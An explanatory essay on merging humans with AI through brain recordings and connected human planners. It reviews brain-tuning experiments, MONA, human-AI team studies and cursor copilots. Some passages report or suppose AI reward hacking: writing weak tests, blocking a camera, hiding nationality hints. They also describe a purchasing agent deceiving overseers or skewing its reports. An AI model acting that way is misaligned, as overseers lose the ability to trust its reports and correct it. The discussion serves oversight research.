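RLHB would read the values of the people who rate answers for an AI company, but it might never scan the people who use the chatbot or live with its effects. It might also use few raters. Donoso notes that brain data from as few as six or eight people have improved AI models, but those models processed language or sound. Six people may be enough to show how brains respond to speech, but they are too few to represent a country's views on assisted dying.

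Donoso expects the cost of brain imaging to concentrate recordings in richer regions. He hopes that universal mechanisms of human thought could partly make up for this by reducing cultural bias. But a shared mechanism can still produce different values. For example, people everywhere may use the same brain regions to respond to a good meal, even if some of them enjoy foods that others consider forbidden.

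Combining several people's signals raises a problem that ratings share but brain recordings make harder to see. Suppose the hospital records three employees as they consider two suppliers:

| | Response to the dependable supplier | Response to the cheap supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Head nurse | 9 | 2 |
| Surgeon | 3 | 4 |
| Accountant | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 10 |

If the hospital adds up the raw signals, the dependable supplier wins. But the nurse's signal may vary more because she cares more, or because her cap fits better. Researchers usually rescale recordings so they can be compared between people. If they set each person's lower response to 0 and higher response to 1, the cheap supplier wins by two to one. The recordings can't show which method is fair. Rescaling gives everyone an equal say, as a vote does, while adding raw signals gives more say to people whose signals vary more.

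The hospital could hold a vote without recording anyone's brain, and the employees could then discuss the result and change their minds. They could also keep some of their reactions to themselves. Donoso recognises that brain data can reveal things before a person decides to act, and he calls for stronger consent procedures and protection for freedom of thought. Those protections would also affect whose values the AI learned, because anyone who refused a recording would be missing from the data.

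## Training AI models on recordings of human thinking

Donoso also wants AI models to learn how people reason from recordings of their brain activity. In niplav's scheme, this would be an input of cognition, but in recorded form. The people would take part only while the model was being developed, not when it was used.

### Copying the process behind an answer

Suppose a company trains a model to imitate a hospital's purchasing manager, using a record of her orders. She always bought from the more dependable supplier, which also charged more. The model could learn to weigh the risk of late deliveries, as she does, or to pick the more expensive supplier. Both rules reproduce her orders perfectly, so the difference appears only when an unreliable supplier raises its prices above the dependable one's and the model that follows price starts buying from it.

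Process supervision trains a model on the steps that led to an answer as well as on the answer. Normally people write out or grade the steps, which is slow and expensive. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) consider using brain recordings instead. They expect recordings to be most useful when people can't easily explain what they did, as when a driver avoids an accident, or when a hidden mental state is of interest, such as an intention to deceive.

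The manager could instead write that she chose the supplier because it delivers on time. A recording is worth making only if it is cheaper or more accurate than her explanation. It might well be more accurate, since people often misjudge their own reasons. But if she chose the supplier because she likes its sales representative, a model trained on an accurate recording would learn to favour him too.

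### Imitating words and brain activity together

Long's 2021 post describes two ways to add brain data to imitation learning. Both came mostly from conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and were meant for imitative amplification, a proposal in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult copies of that model while answering questions. As the model improves, its help lets the person answer harder questions, and the model then learns to imitate those answers. The proposal depends on the model thinking somewhat like the person, because small differences between them could build up over successive rounds.

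In one version, the model learns to predict both the person's sentences and some of her BCI's output. According to Long, predicting all of the output might be too difficult, and unnecessary. If the recordings showed the manager thinking about late deliveries, a model that had learned only to follow price would predict the recordings badly, and training would push it towards a better rule.

In the other version, the model receives the BCI output as extra information but is trained to imitate only the sentences. Hubinger called this "a little bit tricky", because developers don't usually set up machine learning that way. The finished model would also have to work without the recordings, since nobody would be wearing a BCI when it ran.

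### Fine-tuning on brain recordings

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Mineault and colleagues list three ways to do it with brain recordings:

- Adjust a model so that its internal activity matches the brain activity of people who see or hear the same things.
- Have a language model generate "hidden brain tokens", which stand for brain activity, and base its text on them. This resembles the way some models write notes to themselves before they answer.
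- Make a search program, such as one that plays Go, spend its time on the options that a player's brain activity suggests she is considering.

Most experiments with language have used the first method. *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT on brain recordings of people reading a chapter of a book, which made the model better at predicting fMRI activity in the brain's language areas.

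In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) applied the idea to three models that process speech. Eight people had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers added a layer to each model that predicted a listener's brain activity from the audio, then adjusted the model to make the predictions more accurate. They did this separately for each listener and kept one story back for testing.

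The match with brain regions that process language rose by 30% in two of the three models, but did not rise significantly in the third, Whisper. The tuned models also did better on most other tasks, including matching a spoken request to one of 46 actions, such as setting an alarm, but two became slightly worse at recognising emotions.

Moussa and colleagues also ran control experiments. Training on audio paired with brain recordings from other parts of the stories made the models worse, and further training on the audio alone changed little, so the benefit came from information in the matching recordings. In another experiment, they replaced the brain recordings with the internal activity of Llama 2, a text model. This improved one of the speech models slightly more than brain recordings had on the two tasks where the recordings had helped that model most. Someone who only wants a better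 speech model could therefore use a text model instead of brain recordings.

Results on those two tasks are also weak evidence that the model understood more. In one task, the model identifies which speech sounds occur in a clip. In the other, it identifies which of three types of phonetics sentence the clip contains. The researchers treat both as tests of meaning because training on text models improved the results, but neither task requires knowing what the speaker meant. The benefit of brain-tuning shrank as the models got larger, although it grew with the amount of brain data.

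### An experiment with moral judgements

An experiment closer to AI safety found no benefit. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used fMRI recordings of people who read short scenarios and rated how moral each action was. The researchers trained four language models on moral questions from the ETHICS test, with and without the recordings. The table shows the average share of ordinary test questions each model answered correctly.

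| Model | Moral questions only | Moral questions and brain recordings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% |

Two models did better with the recordings and two did worse. Results varied so much between training runs that none of these differences is strong evidence that the recordings helped or hurt, and DeBERTa's average without recordings comes from only three runs.

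The models did not become more like the brain either. Karpov and colleagues used each model to predict brain activity and correlated the predictions with held-out recordings. For RoBERTa, the correlation fell from 0.173 before any fine-tuning to 0.156 after training on both kinds of data. For DeBERTa, it went from 0.271 to 0.273. The models also matched regions involved in moral reasoning no better than they matched regions involved in vision, which served as a control.

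Karpov and colleagues conclude that the field needs larger datasets. This is plausible, but a failure with little data doesn't show that more data would work. Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds, because brain recordings are very noisy.

In 2024, Mineault and colleagues wrote that they had not yet seen a clear demonstration of brain data improving a model in a way directly relevant to safety. Later work has mostly pursued other aims. *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025) tested whether brain recordings of bilingual people reading stories could improve models in several languages. Donoso counts this six-person study among the successes. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa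 and Toneva, 2025) continued the work on speech. "Brain alignment" in that title means that a model's activity predicts brain activity, so a brain-aligned model can still have goals that nobody wants.

### Chain of thought from human brain

Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. In "chain of thought from human brain" (CoTHB), Donoso proposes to use brain recordings to teach a model which steps to take:

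1. A person in a scanner works on a problem and considers a possible next step.
2. The scanner records regions towards the front of the brain that neuroscientists associate with controlling thought and weighing alternatives.
3. Software reduces the recording to a single number, *B*, which is high when the person's brain activity suggests that the step is unreliable.
4. As in RLHB, another model can predict *B* where there is no recording.
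5. Training teaches the AI to avoid steps with a high *B*.

The formula resembles the one for his method of learning values, but it scores one step at a time:

score = *r* − β log(π / π_ref) − γ*B*

Here *r* is a reward model's score for the step, given the problem and the reasoning so far. The middle term again penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, and γ is the weight of the brain signal.

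Suppose the purchasing agent has noted that the cheap supplier is late 10% of the time. It could continue with "so we should never use it" (*r* = 0.8, *B* = 0.9) or "so we should compare the cost of a delay with the saving" (*r* = 0.7, *B* = 0.2). If γ is 0.5 and the drift penalties are equal, the first continuation scores 0.35 and the second scores 0.60, so training favours the second even though people's recorded choices favoured the first.

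If every available step has a high *B*, the whole line of reasoning is probably bad, and the model could learn to go back and try something else. Donoso also imagines the model carrying on when the signals suggest its approach is reliable, switching to another when they suggest it isn't, and investigating the uncertain step separately when they fall in between.

CoTHB would transfer much less of a person's thinking than its name suggests. Like the other brain signals, *B* would show that the manager doubted a step but not why. In ordinary process supervision, people can already mark a step as doubtful and give a reason. To improve on this, the brain signal would have to reliably detect doubts that people don't report. People may also doubt a correct step because it is unfamiliar, or accept a wrong one because it is well written.

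Like RLHB, CoTHB still needs to be tested in experiments, and Donoso acknowledges that nobody knows how much data it would take. People can spend hours or days on hard problems, while scanning sessions are much shorter, so a model might learn how people solve puzzles but not how they plan a hospital's supplies for a year. He suggests splitting long problems into short ones. The closest experiment he found is by Aquino and colleagues (2025), who used recordings from electrodes inside the brain to guide a model in a decision-making task. The electrodes were in the cingulate cortex, part of which helps people evaluate the outcomes of their actions.

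### How much half an hour of recording adds

Hubinger asked how much meaningful data, excluding noise, a person with a BCI would produce in 30 minutes, compared with someone who just types. In the speech experiment, the scanner took an image every two seconds, and the researchers used 30,000 to 50,000 points from each. Half an hour would therefore give about 36 million measurements, though most would be noisy and neighbouring points would largely repeat one another. Someone typing 40 words a minute would produce 1,200 words in the same time.

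The amount of information decoders have extracted is a better guide. The table applies rates collected by Mineault and colleagues to a 30-minute session. As before, typed English counts as one bit per character.

| Activity | Bits per second | Bits in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Typing 120 words a minute without a pause | 10 | 18,000 |
| Typing answers at 40 words a minute | 3.3 | 6,000 |
| Decoding speech with implanted electrodes (best reported) | 13.3 | 24,000 |
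| Decoding text with fMRI | 7.0 | 12,500 |
| Spelling with EEG | 1.3 | 2,400 |
| Choosing between three options with fNIRS | 0.08 | 140 |

Adding the brain rates to the typing rates would be wrong because most of the decoders recovered words, movements or choices, which people can also express with a keyboard. An implant that decodes the sentence the manager is typing adds nothing to that sentence. The relevant measure is how much we can learn about her from the recording that we can't learn from her text.

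For a rough estimate, suppose a decoder judges every ten seconds whether she is satisfied with what she is reading or writing. The EEG decoder for pictures was right 80.68% of the time. If yes and no are equally likely, a decoder with accuracy *a* conveys this many bits per judgement:

1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂ (1 − *a*)

At 80.68% accuracy, each judgement provides about 0.29 bits. Half an hour contains 180 judgements, so the decoder would add about 53 bits, or 0.9% of the 6,000 bits in her answers. If it could read fifteen separate reactions, as Byrnes suggested, with the same accuracy for each, and the reactions were unrelated to one another, it would add about 790 bits, or 13%.

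The true figure today is probably nearer the lower end, because reactions such as disgust and disapproval overlap, her text already reveals some of them, and typing would disturb the EEG. Better decoders could raise the figure, since these rates measure only what people have extracted so far. Brain-tuning needs no decoder because it trains the model on the whole recording, so the control with Llama 2 is a better guide to what the recordings add. That control suggests that text already supplies much of the same information, at least for speech models.

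Some bits are more useful than others, however. If one of the 53 reveals that the manager distrusts a supplier she has just praised, it could be more useful than a page of text. Mineault and colleagues accept that brain data is worth collecting only if it reveals something that behaviour can't or costs less per bit. The lower cost is hard to achieve with a scanner. If an hour of fMRI costs $500 and an hour of a person's time costs $20, a thousand bits would cost about $21 through the scanner and 56 cents from a fast typist. Implants and ultrasound might eventually be cheaper to run at scale, which would make Merge Labs' technology relevant here too.

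### Whether the model would think like a person in new situations

Proponents argue that this training would make models safer because people could anticipate what a model that thinks like them would do, even in situations its developers never considered. But a model might match brain recordings without thinking like a person, because each fMRI measurement blends the activity of so many neurons that different ways of thinking could produce the same recording.

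Brain-tuning also doesn't require the model to use what it learns about the brain. The model only has to contain enough information for the added layer to predict the recording. The purchasing agent could learn to predict the manager's worry about late deliveries in one part of its network while another part kept choosing the highest price. Researchers could check for this by removing the brain-related information from the model's internal activity and seeing whether its decisions changed.

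Even a model that does use the information may have learned to do so only in familiar cases. Suppose the recordings cover two years of ordinary orders, and then an epidemic makes every supplier late. The manager would ring other hospitals and perhaps exceed her budget. The model was not trained on any recordings of her in an emergency, so its predictions of her thinking would be guesses, even if they were accurate for ordinary orders.

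Some evidence from image recognition suggests that brain data can help with unfamiliar cases. Karpov and colleagues mention work by Dapello and colleagues (2022), who trained image models on recordings from macaque monkeys and made them harder to fool with altered pictures. But brain recordings may not be necessary to get this result. Mineault and colleagues describe an experiment in which people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it. Models trained to focus on those parts also became harder to fool, and they matched the activity of neurons in a visual area more closely than before.

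A fair test of the purchasing agent would use emergencies, bribes and other cases that were absent from the training data. Researchers could train one model on the manager's orders plus her brain recordings, a second on her orders plus shuffled recordings, and a third on her orders plus written explanations that cost as much to collect. They could then compare each model's decisions with hers. If the first model agreed with her most often, the recordings would have helped it learn something about her thinking that applies to new cases.

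An AI trained on brain data could plan the way humans do and still pursue a goal that no human wants. The data could also make it better at manipulating people. niplav's version of input of cognition might keep models of people out of the AI, whereas training on brain data builds in a more accurate model of them. An AI that is confident it can predict the manager's answer also has less reason to ask her.

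Human thinking is also not always safe. Mineault and colleagues note that people wage war and favour their own groups, so they recommend copying only selected strengths, such as the ability to cooperate. But a recording of someone negotiating a contract contains both cooperation and favouritism, and researchers would need to know which parts of the signal correspond to each.

### From humans to imitations

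niplav's essay describes a spectrum of human-like systems. It runs from biological humans, through humans with BCIs and computer simulations of whole brains, called emulations, to AI systems that imitate humans. niplav thinks that an imitation deserves much less trust than an emulation in situations unlike those it learned from.

An accurate emulation would process a new situation with the same mechanisms as the original brain. Faced with the epidemic, an emulated manager would presumably think of calling other hospitals because the real one would. A model trained to imitate her has learned only to reproduce what she did before, so its response would be unpredictable.

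A model trained on brain recordings is still an imitation, although it has more data to learn from. More detailed recordings from a wider range of situations would bring it closer to emulation. It is still far from that, because the speech models learned from at most 50,000 blurred points per person.

A system's place on the spectrum also matters less than how well it works. Mineault and colleagues warn that copies of a brain could misbehave if their physical details are wrong or their inputs differ from the original's. An emulation with a small error in its chemistry might act like a person with a brain disorder. A hospital would be better off using a good imitation than such an emulation to order gloves in a normal week.

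## A connected human as the planner inside a running AI system

A model trained to imitate the purchasing manager can only estimate what she would do in an epidemic. If she were connected to the agent while it ran, she could do that thinking herself. This would be a live form of niplav's input of cognition, in which a person takes over a part of the AI's thinking that might otherwise cause harm. It is only a proposal, and it has two versions. The person would either make the long-term plans or predict how people will behave.

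### The human as long-term planner

Suppose the manager decides once a month that the hospital will hold three months' stock of gloves and use at least two suppliers. The agent chooses each week's orders to fit her plan and plans only as far ahead as the next delivery.

The agent is kept short-sighted because many harmful strategies take several steps. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) that agents planning over long periods have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, and that tests are unlikely to uncover this in a sufficiently capable agent. For example, the purchasing agent might spend $500 in January to persuade the hospital to drop a quality check, so that it can save $20,000 in June by buying substandard gloves.

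- An agent that adds up all its future savings scores this plan at −500 + 20,000 = 19,500, and carries it out.
- An agent that counts only the current month scores it at −500, and leaves the quality check alone.

The short-sighted agent would also turn down an honest contract that costs $500 in legal fees now and saves $20,000 later. Telling the two plans apart takes foresight, which the manager provides in niplav's proposal.

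The closest method that researchers have tested is Google DeepMind's *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It trains agents to choose each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action will help later. If the manager values the honest contract at 5,000 and the loss of the quality check at −5,000, and each has an immediate reward of −500, the agent scores them at 4,500 and −5,500.

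In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning one reward for valid tests and another for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so easy that bad programs passed. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. In a simple grid world, the designers wanted an agent to deliver one box. An agent with a long horizon used a box to block a camera so it could collect the reward for two, while the short-sighted agent delivered one.

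These results support the idea of a short horizon, but the agents received the approval only in training, as an ordinary score, whereas niplav's planner would stay connected afterwards. Relying on human foresight may also cause an agent to miss good actions that people don't recognize in advance. In one game of Go, the program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, and they did not recommend the method for the systems of the time.

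In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman dispute that AI would defeat people through superior strategy. If they are right, long-range planning is not the main danger, and having a person do the planning would prevent less harm.

### The human as predictor of people

In the other version, the agent has information about gloves, prices and delivery times but not about people. When a decision depends on whether a sales representative will accept a low offer, or whether the nurses will tolerate thinner gloves, the agent sends the question to the manager.

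Kumar and Garrabrant give several reasons for building AI this way in *Thoughts on Human Models*. The first is that people can check an AI's work more reliably if the AI doesn't know what impresses them. Suppose the agent writes 100 proposals, of which 20 are good, and the manager approves all the good ones. If the agent knows nothing about her, perhaps 8 of the 80 bad proposals also happen to look good, so 20 of the 28 she approves (71%) are good. If it has learned what she likes and makes 40 of the bad ones look good, only 20 of the 60 she approves (33%) are good.

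Software mistakes could also do more damage in an AI that has learned what people value. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of its goal, it might pursue whatever people most dislike, whereas an AI that only solves puzzles would fail at puzzles. An AI with an accurate model of people also has most of what it needs to manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

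They admit that AI without human models would be hard to build and hard to use. Even a task like designing a transport system contains information about the people who will travel on it. Without a model of what people want, an AI also needs an exact specification of its task, and people usually leave out things they care about.

Today's language models make this version harder still, because training on human writing has already given them a great deal of information about people. The designers would have to remove that information or train an agent on something else. Even then, the agent could learn about people from the manager's answers. After training on a few thousand of her predictions about sales representatives, it would have a model of sales representatives, and probably of her too.

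### What the interface would have to carry

| | Human as planner | Human as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| From the AI to the human | Stock levels, prices, forecasts and the options available | The situation and the action the AI is considering |
| From the human to the AI | Targets and limits for the coming months | How likely people are to respond in each way |

Text can carry all of this. For example, "Hold three months' stock, use at least two suppliers and spend at most $40,000 a month" is a complete plan. At one bit per character, it contains fewer than 100 bits, and someone typing 40 words a minute would enter it in about 24 seconds. The planner's colleagues could also read the plan and object to it.

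A brain link might be useful if the agent needed the manager far more often. A program that searches for the best offer might need a prediction for each of 10,000 possible offers. If she took five seconds over each, she would need almost 14 hours. Avoiding this would require a decoder that could extract her whole understanding of the sales representative, so that the agent could consult it without her. Decoders in experiments so far recover only movements, words and simple reactions, and none could recover an opinion she has not yet formed.

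With read access alone, the implant could speed up only her answers, not the agent's questions.

### Whether planning can be cut out of a trained model

niplav's proposal assumes that an AI system has a planning part to replace. Some do. The game-playing program MuZero chooses its moves with a search procedure that looks ahead in a model of the game, and engineers could in principle put a person in place of that procedure.

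But an agent can also learn to plan without being given a planner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push of a box can make the level unsolvable. The agent had no planning module and no explicit model of the game. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from its internal activity which way it would later push a box off each square. The predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets, and altering these internal plans changed the agent's behaviour. The plans appeared in all three of the agent's layers, so the planning was not confined to a single layer that could be removed.

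Language models plan too, at least over a few words. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found internal features for "accountant" that made "an" more likely. Only the largest of the models whose internals they studied, with 14 billion parameters, did this consistently. The features seemed to represent the word whether or not the model was planning to use it, so disabling them would probably also damage what the model knows about accountants.

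The location of a plan also differs between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets and swapped parts of their internal activity to see what changed the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, control of the rhyme moved from the last word of the first line to the line break after it, mostly through five small components called attention heads. In every other model they tested, the rhyme continued to depend on the last word. In the larger of these models, classifiers could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, but changing that activity had almost no effect on the rhyme. An engineer who removed activity that looked like a plan could therefore remove something the model wasn't using.

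The best evidence for a separable part comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Researchers found a small set of internal patterns in the model Claude that hold the intermediate steps of its silent reasoning. Each pattern corresponds to a word. When they deleted the contents of this "J-space", Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

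That cut removes much more than long-term planning. The purchasing agent could no longer do its short-term work either, because it needs several steps of reasoning to work out whether this week's delivery will arrive before the gloves run out. Anthropic's researchers could also write to the J-space. While Claude was working out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and Claude answered six. A person's plan might be written into a model the same way, but because the patterns correspond to words, typing the words would be easier.

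The designers would probably leave the model intact and tell it to follow a plan that the manager writes. Her plan replaces the AI's, but the AI can still make plans of its own.

### Long-term aims in the parts left to the AI

Short-sighted training does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Language models, for example, learn by predicting the next word and still write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA only removes a reason to learn long harmful strategies, and that an agent might still follow one, for example if its developers had given it a "character" with aims of its own. The purchasing agent could slightly favour one supplier every week until the other closed its local depot, even though each order fit the manager's plan.

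The agent also provides the information she plans with. If it leaves a supplier out of its summary, she can't include that supplier in her plan. MONA has the same weakness because its agents still have an incentive to influence whoever approves their actions.

The manager would also have to be careful about letting results influence what she approves. In another MONA experiment, a model summarized loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to grant the loan. With ordinary training, it learned to hint at the nationality through the summary's tone. MONA prevented this, but the hints returned when the researchers based approval on the loan decisions that followed each summary. The manager would therefore have to approve steps because they seem sensible beforehand. If she rewarded whatever had led to low costs in a quarter, the agent could again be rewarded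 for tricks she hadn't noticed. But people also learn to plan better by looking at results.

### The human as the slowest component

As long as AI systems are weaker than people, the AI limits what a connected human and AI can do together. niplav expects the human to become the bottleneck once the AI is more capable than the human.

Suppose a purchasing task takes 60 minutes of AI work and 10 minutes of the manager's time. If the AI becomes *s* times faster and the manager's speed stays the same, the task takes 60/*s* + 10 minutes.

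| AI speed | Total time | Manager's share | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 minutes | 14% | 1× |
| 2 times faster | 40 minutes | 25% | 1.75× |
| 10 times faster | 16 minutes | 63% | 4.4× |
| 100 times faster | 10.6 minutes | 94% | 6.6× |
| No limit | 10 minutes | 100% | 7× |

However fast the AI becomes, the hospital's system can never be more than seven times faster than it was. If a rival's AI also did the manager's share, and the whole task originally took it 70 minutes, it would need 42 seconds at 100 times the speed.

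A brain link would hardly raise this limit, because the manager spends most of her ten minutes thinking. If a tenfold faster link made her about 1.1 times as fast overall, as in the earlier calculation, the limit would rise from 7 to about 7.7. Her share of the time might even grow, because niplav expects capable AI systems to use increasingly alien concepts that someone or something has to translate for her.

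She could save much more time by planning for many orders at once. If a ten-minute plan covers 100 orders, it adds only six seconds to each. An order would then take 60.1 minutes with the original AI and 0.7 minutes with the faster one, a speedup of about 86 times. But the agent would make 100 purchases in an hour before she planned again, which would give it more room to pursue a strategy of its own. Planning more often would keep the agent's horizon short but slow down the work. It is also harder to predict people in bulk, because each negotiation raises new questions.

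The rival's owners would have a commercial reason to leave the human out even if their AI had no goal of removing her.

### Whether human-AI teams outperform AI alone

A slower system could still be worth using if the person improved its decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the human-AI teams did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium-sized effect. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers, so some of the figures may be wrong.

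The same team's 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, had found a similar pattern. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the result depended on who was better at the task. The combination beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the person alone 55%, and the two together 69%. These results are discouraging for merging, because its advocates want it mainly for the time when AI is more capable than people.

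More hopefully for niplav's proposal, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, as the manager and the purchasing agent would. They caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) examines why people add so little. The researchers gave the same questions to people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and chose between their answers based on confidence. This raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

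Showing people the AI's two most likely answers helped them mainly on questions the AI had answered correctly by itself, and didn't significantly improve their results on questions it had got wrong. Xu and colleagues also split questions into parts and gave people the parts the AI was unsure of. This helped with some factual and reading questions but not with detecting deception, which is what a human planner would most need to do.

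Two other studies are closer to the manager's job. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest to predict which new ventures would succeed. Combining the best human's forecasts with the best model's gave no improvement over the model alone. The researchers only combined finished forecasts, so people and AI working together might have done better. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), doctors with an AI assistant gave worse medical advice than leading models alone. If the doctors had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the assistant's. The doctors knew things the AI missed, but they left out much of what it recommended.

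Some teams do succeed. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites a study in which people and AI together assessed the quality of medical evidence with 89–96% accuracy, better than either alone. A hospital might also accept slightly worse orders in return for protection against a rare, disastrous plan, a benefit that average accuracy doesn't measure. But the manager would protect the hospital only if she recognised such a plan, and Xu's results give little reason to expect that she would.

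### When a slower system could survive

Speed matters less in some markets than in others. Gloves take days to arrive, so a hospital gains almost nothing by ordering them in 42 seconds instead of ten minutes. For a share trader, or a company defending its network against an automated attack, the extra minutes could decide the outcome.

Customers and regulators could also demand human planning. An insurer might charge a hospital less if a named person sets its purchasing plans. Bengio and colleagues propose a much stricter rule, that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and tightly control the resources needed to make them. If every country with enough computing power enforced this rule, the manager's fastest rivals would disappear.

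She could follow such rules using a keyboard. The rules would also have to ensure that she did the planning herself. A hospital in a hurry could let the AI write the plan and give her ten seconds to approve it, which would return the long-term planning to the AI.

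## Cursors and robot arms steered jointly by a brain and an AI

If the purchasing manager only makes the plans, the agent still chooses every order. She could also help choose the actions, which is niplav's input of policies. Working systems already do this with cursors and robot arms. EEG is too noisy to steer either well, so engineers add an AI "copilot" that does part of the steering, an arrangement they call shared control or shared autonomy.

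### Mixing two commands

The simplest method is to mix the person's command with the AI's. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the usual formula:

executed command = (1 − α) × person's command + α × AI's command

Here α is the AI's weight. At 0 the person has full control, and at 1 the AI does. Suppose a person wants to move a cursor left at 4 cm per second, but the AI has misread her and steers right at the same speed. Counting movement to the right as positive, the formula gives:

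| AI's weight (α) | Calculation | What the cursor does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 4 = −1.6 | Moves left at 1.6 cm/s |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 4 = 0 | Stands still |
| 0.7 | 0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × 4 = 1.6 | Moves right at 1.6 cm/s |

If the user and the AI steer in opposite directions, the cursor follows the command with the larger weight, but moves more slowly than if they agreed. If the user steers up while the AI steers sideways, and the weights are equal, the cursor moves diagonally, towards something neither was aiming for.

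The weight alone determines the cursor's direction only when both commands are equally strong. If the person steered left at 4 cm per second and the AI steered right at 12, the cursor would move right even at α = 0.3, because 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 12 = 0.8. Designers therefore also have to limit the strength of the AI's commands so that the person can override them. If both sides have the same top speed and α is below 0.5, a person steering at full speed will always override the AI.

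Control can also pass back and forth between the person and the machine, or each can handle a different part of the task, with one moving the arm, for example, and the other closing its gripper. Some systems change α from moment to moment, for instance by raising it when the AI is more confident about what the person wants.

### The UCLA cursor copilot

In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) built one AI copilot for a cursor and another for a robot arm. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in September 2025. Three of the four participants had no disability, and the fourth was a man whose legs were paralysed by a spinal cord injury.

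Their decoder had to tell four actions apart. The paralysed man tried to move his left leg to go left, his right leg to go right and both legs to go up, and he kept still to go down. The other participants moved their hands and feet. A neural network picked out patterns in the latest second of EEG. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements over time, turned those patterns into a speed and direction and kept adjusting as the signals drifted.

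EEG also picks up eye movements, and people who steer a cursor to the left tend to look left. To keep the decoder from relying on eye movements, the researchers trained it on a task in which an instruction such as "left leg" could appear in any of eight places on the screen, so where the person looked did not indicate the right answer. They later tried to predict the instruction's position from the network's internal activity and were right 8% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

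In the cursor task, a target lit up in one of eight positions around a circle, and the participant had to hold the cursor on it for half a second. The copilot received the cursor's position and the decoded commands, but not the EEG or the identity of the target. It was given the nine possible target positions (the eight on the circle and the centre) and had to infer from the cursor's movements which one the person was aiming for.

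At each moment the copilot gave every possible target a "charge" between 0 and 1, and each target pulled on the cursor like a magnet. The program multiplied the decoded velocity by 0.6 and the copilot's pull by 0.3, then added the results. When the two pointed in opposite directions, the cursor followed the person's command unless the pull was more than twice as strong. But the pull roughly doubled whenever the distance to a target halved, so the copilot could have much more influence near a target than these weights suggest.

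Lee and colleagues trained the copilot entirely with a simulated user, whose commands arrived late and often pointed the wrong way. They rewarded the copilot whenever the cursor moved closer to the user's target.

With the copilot, the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute and the other participants 2.1 times as many, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, which cites the published article. The preprint gives 4.3 and 2.3. Most of the improvement came at the end of each movement. Participants first reached the target only slightly sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the median time they then spent trying to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

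Participants also hit nearly every target, but this is weak evidence that the copilot was using their commands, because they had 24 seconds for each target and could pass over wrong ones without penalty. A cursor that visited all eight targets in turn at 5 cm per second would need about 14 seconds, so it would always succeed without any input from a brain. The higher speed and straighter paths are better evidence. Feeding the copilot random commands instead of decoded ones would show how much it depended on the person's commands.

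### Moving blocks with a robot arm

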